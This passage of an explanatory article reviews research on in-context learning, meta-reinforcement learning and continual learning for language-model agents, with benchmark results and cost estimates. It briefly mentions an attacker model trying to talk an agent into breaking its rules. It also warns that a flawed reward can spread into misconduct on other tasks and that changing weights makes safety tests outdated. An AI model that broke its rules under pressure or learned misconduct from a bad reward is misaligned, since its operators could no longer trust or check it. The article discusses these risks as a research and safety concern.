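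A prompt like this is strange text, because biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion from the strange joins. (The proof assumes a simple statistical process behind the text and a model that has learned it perfectly.)

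They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In some settings, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered only when more were added. The prompt's unfamiliar format may cause this, and it could also explain why 15 examples nearly halved the smallest GPT-3 model's score on LAMBADA.

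In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept. It also failed when the prompt used a concept absent from training. If large models had the same limit, the context could only determine which already learned task a model performs, and Amodei's claim would be false for any job that was really new.

### How many tasks a model needs before it can learn a new one

Five concepts are very few. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplies eight input numbers by eight fixed coefficients, sums the results and adds noise. The model read up to 16 input-answer pairs that followed one rule, and predicted each answer from the pairs before it.

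There are two good ways to do this. One is to memorize the training rules, check how well each fits the pairs so far and average their predictions accordingly. This is the strategy in Xie's theory, and no other strategy gets a lower loss on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, which calculates the coefficients directly from the examples and therefore works for any rule:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{T}y$$

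X holds the inputs, y the answers, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model matched the memorizing strategy and did badly on new rules. With more tasks, it began to do better on new rules than memorizing would allow. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data from the same tasks moved the model away from ridge regression below that threshold, but made it better at new rules above it.

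A lack of repetition doesn't explain the switch. Every model in the main comparison trained on 128 million sequences, so even with 32,768 tasks, each task's rule appeared about 3,900 times.

This is some of the best evidence for Amodei's emphasis on breadth, because adding data helped or hurt depending on how varied the tasks were. The threshold also only roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially. A model evidently doesn't need a training task close to every task it will face.

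But the new rules differed from the old ones only in their coefficients. Every task was still a linear regression, so the experiment shows that a model can learn new cases of a familiar kind of problem from context. Raventós and colleagues say that it is unclear how to sort web text into tasks and measure its diversity, so nobody can tell whether a language model is above or below such a threshold. The threshold also depended on the network's size. It was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because that network had less room to memorize.

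They conclude that Bayesian inference over the pre-training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. Much of Xie's idea still holds, since ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer for someone who considers every possible rule. It is unclear why training produces ridge regression when memorizing the pre-training tasks would give a lower loss. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, which suggests that a pressure towards simpler solutions plays a part.

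### What RL can add

In all these experiments, someone other than the model chose the examples. An agent in an unfamiliar program has to produce its own by trying a command, noticing that the result is wrong and changing its plan. Published text often leaves out such false starts. RL on multi-step tasks gives the model direct practice at correcting them, because it rewards attempts that recover from an error and not those that keep repeating it.

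In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) accept that a model's predictions can improve as observations fill its context. But they argue that in-context learning alone doesn't lead today's agents to choose actions in order to learn from them, and that the gains disappear along with the context.

Ordinary RL gives a model little reason to do otherwise, because the environment and the context both reset after each attempt. Suppose that an agent has a familiar method that works half the time. It could instead try an unfamiliar method that has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working (again, invented numbers). For a single attempt the familiar method is better. If the agent gets three attempts and remembers them, it should try the unfamiliar one first:

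| | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar method throughout | 0.5 successes | 1.5 successes |
| Unfamiliar method first, then whichever is better | 0.4 successes | 1.8 successes |

Ordinary RL rewards the choice that is better in the first column. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) rewards the choice that is better in the second. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, had the agent make several attempts at the same task in a row and keep its memory from one attempt to the next. The memory was cleared only when a new task began. If G⁽ᵉ⁾ is the reward from attempt e, training maximizes

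$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{n} G^{(e)}\right]$$

over many tasks M, instead of the reward from one isolated attempt. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth taking if it raises the reward later. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, explains, this total makes it necessary to explore a new task quickly.

Two kinds of learning therefore happen at different speeds, which is what the name RL² refers to. RL changes the weights slowly, over many tasks. The trained network then adapts quickly to each new task through its internal activity, with its weights fixed.

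Duan and colleagues used small recurrent networks, an older design that carries forward a fixed-size memory. In one test, the network played a row of slot machines with unknown odds. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, it won 6.7 times on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method designed for this problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 439 times against 464. When the team trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it caught up, so the gap came from the RL procedure rather than the network.

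In another test, the network had to find a target in a small maze, using a first-person view. On new mazes, successful searches took an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. The third, fourth and fifth attempts took 42.6 to 43.9 steps, showing no further improvement. The network had trained with only two attempts per maze, and it sometimes forgot where the target was. Results varied widely between runs, and these figures come from the best one.

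### Several attempts at an unfamiliar game

The slot machines and mazes in those tests were new cases of games that the network had practised. A language model starts with much more general knowledge, so the habit of learning from earlier attempts might carry over to games it has never practised. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack. The model had three attempts at each task, with the full record of earlier attempts in its context, and its reward was the number of successes. For comparison, the team also ran ordinary RL on the same games, rewarding single attempts.

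They then tested the models on two games that were absent from training. In one, the model had to find its way through a maze that it could see only locally. The other was Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. These were the success rates on the third attempt:

| | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Cross-episode RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
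| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The model with cross-episode training improved from each attempt to the next in both games, while the model with ordinary RL soon stopped improving or got worse.

Ordinary RL supplied 23 of the 33 points gained in the maze result, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. It also produced most of the increase in exploration. After a failed first attempt, the model reached an average of 1.6 new states on its second attempt before RL, 4.1 after ordinary RL and 4.7 after cross-episode RL. This fits the idea that RL on multi-step tasks already teaches a model to try something different.

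In Mastermind, nearly all the improvement came from cross-episode training. Mastermind is a lot like Wordle, which was in the training set, so it was less new to the model than the term "unseen" suggests. The resemblance can't fully explain the improvement, since ordinary RL also included Wordle and didn't help. A more serious problem is that the model with ordinary RL had never trained with a record of several attempts in its context, but was tested with one. Researchers could separate the effect of the format from that of the reward by training a model with the record of earlier attempts in its context but rewarding it only for the current one.

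Larger models gained most on the third attempt. A model with 14 billion weights sometimes did slightly worse on the first attempt than a smaller one, and Lin and colleagues interpret this as the model gathering information before trying to win. For this comparison they chose the checkpoint of each model with the highest third-attempt score, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The 32,000-token context allowed only three attempts, and the models were trained on only five games.

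### Different tasks in the same place

An employee's tasks usually vary, while the office, the software and the customers stay the same. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for this situation. The agent works through a series of tasks in one environment, and between tasks it rewrites a short note that goes into its next prompt. The credit for each task is the average of its own reward and the rewards of all later tasks in the series. If the agent fails the first of four tasks but discovers something that lets it solve the other three, the first attempt gets a credit of 0.75. In ordinary RL it would get 0. A note also gets almost all its credit from the tasks that come after it, so training favours notes that help with those tasks.

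One training game is a walk across a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The agent moves by choosing A, B, C or D, and in each new environment these letters stand for different directions. Nobody tells the agent which is which. If holes surround it on three sides, it has a 75% chance of falling in on its first move, however clever it is. These are the success rates of Qwen3-8B:

| | First task in the series | Fourth task |
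|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 28% |
| After training | 45% | 76% |

The model improved on the first task, where it had no note to help it, so part of the gain is better play. But its advantage on the fourth task grew from 10 points to 31, and that extra gain must come from finding out what the letters mean and passing it on. Chen and colleagues add that giving the whole series a single total reward, as Lin's team did, didn't work on this game in early experiments, whereas giving credit task by task did.

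After training on the frozen lake alone, the model also scored higher in a game about combining elements by secret recipes and in a simulated computer terminal. The terminal result is weak evidence that the habit of learning carried over, because the model did no better on later tasks than on early ones. The researchers warn about this and suggest that the terminal tasks had too little in common. When the model repeated one terminal task, its later attempts went better. But RL on chat improved coding in Yin's experiments, so ordinary RL on the frozen lake might have raised the terminal scores too.

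The team then trained a model with 27 billion weights on three science and engineering domains. In one of them, the agent looks for low-cost routes across a grid and sees the costs near its path only after each trip. Before training, the model did worse on later trips than on the first, even though its prompt now contained part of the cost map and its own note. More information in the context doesn't automatically help, and here the model had to learn to use it through RL. The trained model roughly matched Alibaba's stronger Qwen3.8-Max in all three domains. The comparison favours the trained model, because it had practised in those domains and the researchers ran Qwen3.8-Max at low reasoning effort.

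### Games without instructions

All of these models are small. For the largest models, the most relevant public test is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of visual games from the ARC Prize Foundation that come with no instructions. The player has to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning from the results of its own actions. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player that forgets the first level has to discover its rules again. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that only the organizers run, and 55 private games for competitions.

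The score depends on how fast the player learns as well as on whether it wins. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions the model took, a, with a baseline h from people playing for the first time:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions, a model that finishes levels slowly can score very low, and a steep rise in the score can overstate the improvement in ability.

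When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the same harness. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It also reduced the games to logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them, much like the notes Chen's agents learned to write.

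This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents explore only by chance, since random exploration would waste many actions. Amayuelas and colleagues could reply that efficient play doesn't prove curiosity in their sense. They propose a stricter test of whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that have similar value to the task.

With a different harness, Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9%. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. What a model has learned about a game exists only in its context, so the model loses whatever the harness drops. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown this with GPT-5.6 Sol. In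 one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the two figures come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. But the 99.9% is arguably the better measure of what fixed weights can learn from a context window, because the adapter lets the model keep more of its own thinking, while the Standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes.

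Some of the improvement since March may come from better vision rather than better learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, keeping their logic as close to the originals as possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although frontier models of its time scored below 1% on the original games. Those models may have been able to work out the rules but had trouble seeing the grid or reasoning about space.

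As with other commercial models, outsiders cannot tell from either score where Astra's ability came from, because OpenAI credits its work on pre-training, RL and alignment only in general terms. Any developer can see from the public games what the benchmark looks like, and could build thousands of similar games and run meta-RL on them. If OpenAI did this, Astra would still have had to learn the rules of each semi-private game from its context, as Duan's network had to learn each new maze. But its success would then be evidence of learning within a practised type of game, and much weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar kind of work. If Astra never trained on anything similar, the same score would be far stronger evidence for Amodei's claim. OpenAI could find out which stage mattered by running the games on the model from before RL and on a version whose RL included no games.

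## Whether learning in context can replace updating the weights

An ARC-AGI-3 player can forget each game once it ends. But an agent that works for one company for a year has to carry what it learns from task to task, and the record of its work will probably outgrow its context window. Its developer can save the experience as text and keep the weights fixed, or train the model on the experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses the term "continual learning" loosely, to include both methods.

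### The same agent with and without weight updates

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same tasks. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent had to fix bugs in the Python library xarray (22 tasks), handle files through a set of simulated apps (21), measure temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory (22), and repair faulty queries to a financial database (44). Tasks in the same environment have a lot in common, such as the layout of the code or the names of the database tables.

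The researchers measured the agent's success rate over 16 attempts at each new task, before it could learn from them. The agent then made one or two more rounds of unscored practice attempts. Any gain over an agent that never learned therefore had to come from earlier tasks. The researchers ran every method on five orderings of the tasks.

The agent learned in context by rereading complete records of its past attempts, including the grader's feedback, up to a limit of 75,776 tokens. It learned through weight updates using either GRPO or SDPO, a form of the self-distillation that Patel favours. SDPO's teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that sees a successful attempt at the same task, or the feedback if no attempt succeeded.

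| Success rate (%) | Xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

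Context alone raised the average by 20.6 points, and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Adding GRPO to context raised it by only another 2.2 points, and the averages for context with and without GRPO each have a standard error of about 1 point.

The last three rows of the table use the best of four rules for filling the context. The benefit of weight updates depended on the rule:

| What the context kept | Weights fixed | With SDPO | With GRPO |
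|---|---|---|---|
| Latest attempts, including failures | 46.3 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Latest successes | 47.9 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| Earliest attempts, including failures | 43.5 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Earliest successes | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.6 |

GRPO helped most when the context held the earliest attempts, including failures, where it raised the score by 6.3 points. It improved the score in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. But leaving out the failures raised the score by 5.9 points without any training, so RL helped little more here than a better choice of which attempts to keep in the context did.

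This was a test of fast learning, and GRPO made only eight weight updates per task, or fewer than 200 in each of the three smaller environments, compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In the database environment, which had twice as many tasks, GRPO alone slightly outscored context alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried two larger sets, with 32 tasks on another code library and 64 on another database. Adding GRPO to context raised the score by 6.4 points on the first set and 4.3 on the second, although they tested only one task order. Weight updates may therefore matter more as a model gains more experience.

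The set-up also let the model repeat a task from the same starting state, which employees usually can't do, as Patel points out. GRPO compared 16 attempts at the same task, and the context method could keep the best of those 16.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Context seems to have helped by reducing how much the agent had to explore. In the records of the attempts, an agent that could reread its past work spent fewer steps searching the code, reading the apps' documentation and surveying the laboratory. In the app environment, it soon almost stopped looking up documentation. Its successful attempts were also shorter than those of the agent without experience.

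The agent also skipped work that has to be redone for every task. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. An agent that knows the tables can still write a wrong query, so by skipping this step it lost a chance to catch its mistakes.

Adding GRPO kept the reduction in lookups and brought back some of the checks. In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request the roommates' shares. In a sample attempt with context alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. With GRPO added, it calculated the correct share of $29.75, read back all three requests and then finished. The agent passed this task in all 16 attempts with GRPO added, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone.

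A plausible reason is that an agent picks up shortcuts as well as knowledge from old records, while RL rewards attempts that succeed and so favours checks that catch errors. Mirtaheri and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, since that would take an experiment that forces or prevents the checks. One of their examples shows that checking isn't enough. In a task about order quantities, the agent with context and GRPO ran a query in every attempt and passed 2 of 16, while the agent with context and SDPO never ran one and passed 6.

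The team also tested agents that had learned in both ways, removing one part at a time. On the xarray tasks, one agent scored 43.8% with both parts, 32.1% with its new weights but no saved records, and 23.6% with the records but its original weights. Some of the improvement therefore lasted without the context. The agent had already practised these tasks, so it may have memorized some solutions. In the app environment, the new weights without the records did worse than the original model, which suggests that RL had partly taught the agent to use that particular context.

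### A task on which weight updates won

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, got the opposite result. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, had to follow several complex rules in its instructions while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The agent attempted each of 100 scenarios once, in five groups of 20. This ruled out GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same scenario. The team instead used SDPO, PPO and REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient method, and stored the attempts so that each could contribute to many updates.

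| Share of rules-following attempts (%) | Later scenarios, before training on them | All scenarios at the end | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | 27.2 | |
| Examples in context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

(Forgetting is the average drop from the best score on a group of scenarios to the final score on that group.)

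The final scores include scenarios the model had trained on, so the scores on later scenarios are better evidence of transfer. On those, SDPO still did more than twice as well as putting examples in context.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Mirtaheri's agents lacked facts, such as how an app's commands work, and a record of earlier attempts supplied them. Fallah's agent already had the rules in its instructions but had to follow them under pressure, which is a change in conduct, and RL seems to generalize conduct more easily than new skills. The studies also used very different amounts of SDPO training. Fallah's system kept each attempt available for up to 50 updates, while Mirtaheri's made only three updates per task. SDPO's poor result in the larger comparison is therefore weak evidence against self-distillation in general.

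Fallah and colleagues call their system a prototype, and they tested it on one kind of task with one small model.

### What a long context costs

A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context so that later tokens can refer back to them. In each layer, parts of the network called key-value heads store two lists of numbers: a key, which later tokens use to find relevant material, and a value, which holds the material itself. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores every number in 2 bytes. Each token then takes

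$$2 \times 60 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 245{,}760 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 0.25 MB. A million tokens take about 246 GB, slightly more than three Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB each can hold. If six months of work fills 13 to 26 million tokens, as Amodei's comparison implies, the memory comes to between 3.2 and 6.4 terabytes for one worker.

Every agent with its own history needs its own store, whereas all users can share one set of weights. The model must also reread the stored numbers for each token it writes, which slows its answers. Storing each number in one byte would halve the memory. Some network designs keep a compact summary of old tokens, though the summary may lose details.

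Mirtaheri's agents had a much smaller context allowance and filled it quickly. When the context kept the latest attempts, including failures, it held records from an average of only 6.4 of the 21 earlier xarray tasks by the end, and 18.8 of 43 in the database environment.

More history can also fail to help before the context window is full. With fixed weights, giving the model records that included failures left the database score at 28.5% or slightly lower, which was no better than giving it no experience. Using only records of successes raised the score to nearly 33%. The choice of records therefore matters, but these results don't show whether length itself does harm.

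Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested longer sequences in a simulated Gmail. Each step depended on the one before, as when the agent creates a label, renames it and applies it to an email. The whole history stayed in the context. After SFT on a stronger agent's work, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights had these results:

| Steps in the chain | Chains completed | Success per step this implies |
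|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 74% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 72% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 76% |

Harrington and colleagues attribute the decline in completed chains to the growing history and increasingly distant cues. But a chain fails if any step fails, so completion would fall with length even if accuracy at each step stayed the same. The last column, which assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, shows no decline. The chains may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that long histories are harmless.

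Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter doesn't settle the question either, because the adapter both shortened the text and preserved more of the model's reasoning. A clean test would add more and more irrelevant history while keeping the task and the useful records fixed. It would also have to measure whether the agent improves, because finding a fact in a long document is easier than learning from a year of mixed results.

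### Notes, playbooks and retrieval

Keeping less text in the context saves memory. In the example model, a note of 2,000 tokens takes about 0.5 GB, compared with 18.6 GB for the 75,776 tokens available to Mirtaheri's agents. Retrieval instead stores old records outside the context and loads only those that seem relevant to the current task.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared such methods with keeping the full history. Each of their six tasks is a long series of related problems with something hidden to learn. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more for using fewer exploratory queries. The database has misleading table names and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. Halfway through, a reorganization makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong.

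To separate learning from general ability, the team ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward and r_max is the highest possible average. A system that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. Some of the results were:

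| Model | Memory | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Retrieval (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Playbook (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notes | 9.4% | $13.30 |

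Full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain of all 12 systems. With GPT-5.4, writing notes instead cut the cost by about a fifth and the gain by more than half. The playbook, a set of written lessons that the system updates after each problem, cost over three times as much as full history, and the agent learned less from it. The paper's claim that plain history beats dedicated memory systems has exceptions, since retrieval matched full history with the same model and notes did slightly better than full history with Gemini. Many of the differences are within the margins of error.

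Notes lose information because the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. In another of Asawa's tasks, the agent maps radio transmitters that fall silent for long periods. An agent that notes only the signals it can detect now will lose track of a silent transmitter that appeared in two earlier scans. Notes have an advantage when conditions change and earlier knowledge becomes useful again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes carried over the most from one version of a task to the next, while GPT-5.4 with full history carried over almost nothing and improved through repeated exposure to the same version.

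Even the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, despite feedback that their answers were incorrect. The tested models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates weights, so the remaining three quarters doesn't show that weight updates would help.

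External memory looks more effective when the same task comes back. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried 97 tasks four times each. Without memory, 24.8% of its attempts succeeded. A memory built from feedback raised this by 14.9 percentage points, and the number of tasks solved rose from 26 on the first try to 48 on the fourth. The agent could have saved solutions to particular tasks, so these gains may not carry over to new ones.

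### Using past rewards without changing the weights

Text isn't the only way to use saved experience. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, store each past situation with the action the agent took and the reward that followed. When the agent reaches a similar situation, the system retrieves those records and estimates how much better or worse than average each action turned out. It then adjusts the model's scores for the possible actions directly:

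$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\,\hat A(s,a)$$

Here z is the score the frozen model gives action a in situation s, Â is the estimated advantage, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Converting the adjusted scores to probabilities multiplies each action's old probability by exp(βÂ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The best policy for RL with a drift penalty has the same form, but this system makes the adjustment when it chooses an action, without changing the weights.

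For example, suppose the model has a 30% chance of using a website's search box and a 70% chance of browsing its menu. In similar situations, searching earned 0.8 on average and browsing earned 0.2, with an overall average of 0.5. The advantages are therefore +0.3 and −0.3. With β = 5, the chance of searching rises to about 90%.

Li and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, giving the agent five attempts in a row at each task. Averaged over all attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 35.6% of the time without learning, 41.4% with full records of earlier attempts in its context, and about 47% with the adjusted scores. This supports the idea that an agent can use past rewards more effectively than by rereading them. As in *Learning on the Job*, though, the agent repeated the same tasks.

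The paper also claims that its method outperforms fine-tuned agents on WebArena at less than a thirtieth of the cost, but this comparison is much weaker because the fine-tuned agents used Llama-3.1-70B instead of Gemini. The method depends on recognizing which situations are alike and on another language model's estimate of how much each step contributed. It can favour actions that have worked before, but it doesn't give the model new facts to reason with.

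### Moving experience from the context into the weights

If context learns quickly but takes up memory, an agent could learn there first and train on the result later. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, tested this on 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games. The agent first tried each task several times with its earlier tries in the context. The researchers then took the recorded tries and, at each step, asked the model what it would do next if it had read the whole record. They trained the model to make the same choice without the record:

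$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a'_t \mid h_t), \qquad a'_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid h_t, \tau)$$

The whole record is τ, h_t is the part of a try up to step t, and a′_t is the action chosen with hindsight by the original model, θ₀. Suppose that the agent wasted ten steps in the wrong file before it found the bug. The model with the full record would open the right file at once, and training teaches the other copy to do so too. This needs no further attempts in the environment. (In practice, the team condensed the records and combined many steps into one training sequence.)

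| | Software tasks solved | Text-adventure score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in the context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Ordinary SFT on the records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Training on choices made with hindsight | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Training on the hindsight choices kept 65% of the gain from context on the software tasks and 93% of it in the games. Ordinary SFT kept almost none of it, probably because it also copied the wasted steps. PPO solved only 17.7% of the software tasks after using 9.6 times as many attempts, so learning in context first was a far more efficient way to train the weights.

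This is good evidence that Patel's plan can work for practised tasks. But the model was tested on the same tasks it had practised, so it could do well by remembering each solution. Gou's team also used in-house models, which makes the results hard for others to check.

One training run drew on up to 61.7 million tokens of experience. The example model would need about 15 terabytes to hold all of that in its context at once, but a retrieval system that finds the right record can load only that record. The 76.4% in effect measures this case. Training loses about a third of the benefit on software but removes the need to find the record.

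### What can go wrong when a deployed model changes

Updating a model's weights can damage old abilities, but so can changing only its prompt. Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, then finance questions, then biology. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved finance performance by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when GEPA then rewrote the instructions for biology. A form of self-distillation that kept the model close to its previous version was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three subjects.

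The same self-distillation method did badly when facts changed. The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to teach the model new facts, then tested it on those and on facts that had stayed the same. With self-distillation, the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1 between the first and third updates. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned fewer than GEPA and was the only full weight-update method to avoid this trade-off, but it did poorly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise. A developer would have to know what kind of change to expect before choosing a method.

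Updates from different users can also conflict. If one company stores prices in cents and another in dollars, training a shared model on the first company's work could cause errors at the second. To avoid this, a developer can give each customer a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Mirtaheri's and Fallah's teams both used LoRA, the most common type of adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 32, the size Mirtaheri's team used, has 1.6% as many numbers to train. However, each customer's adapter learns only from that customer's experience.

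Saved text can also cause interference. When Mirtaheri's team moved an agent's records from one environment to another, the records improved performance on xarray but reduced it in the apps, whichever environment they came from.

A developer's safety tests apply only to the weights it tested, so if the weights change every day, last month's results may no longer hold. Fallah's experiments show how quickly updates can affect a model. With REINFORCE++, performance improved when the system kept attempts for up to 25 updates and collapsed when it kept them for 50. A flaw in one task's reward can also lead to misconduct on other tasks, so a developer would have to test much more than the skill it meant to improve, and keep an earlier version to return to. A frozen model's behaviour can change with its notes too, but an operator can read and delete a bad note much more easily than find one lesson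 among billions of weights.

Cursor already updates its Tab model from use, but it has an enormous amount of feedback on one narrow task. A developer whose assistant learns a single customer's business would have far less data to detect a bad update.
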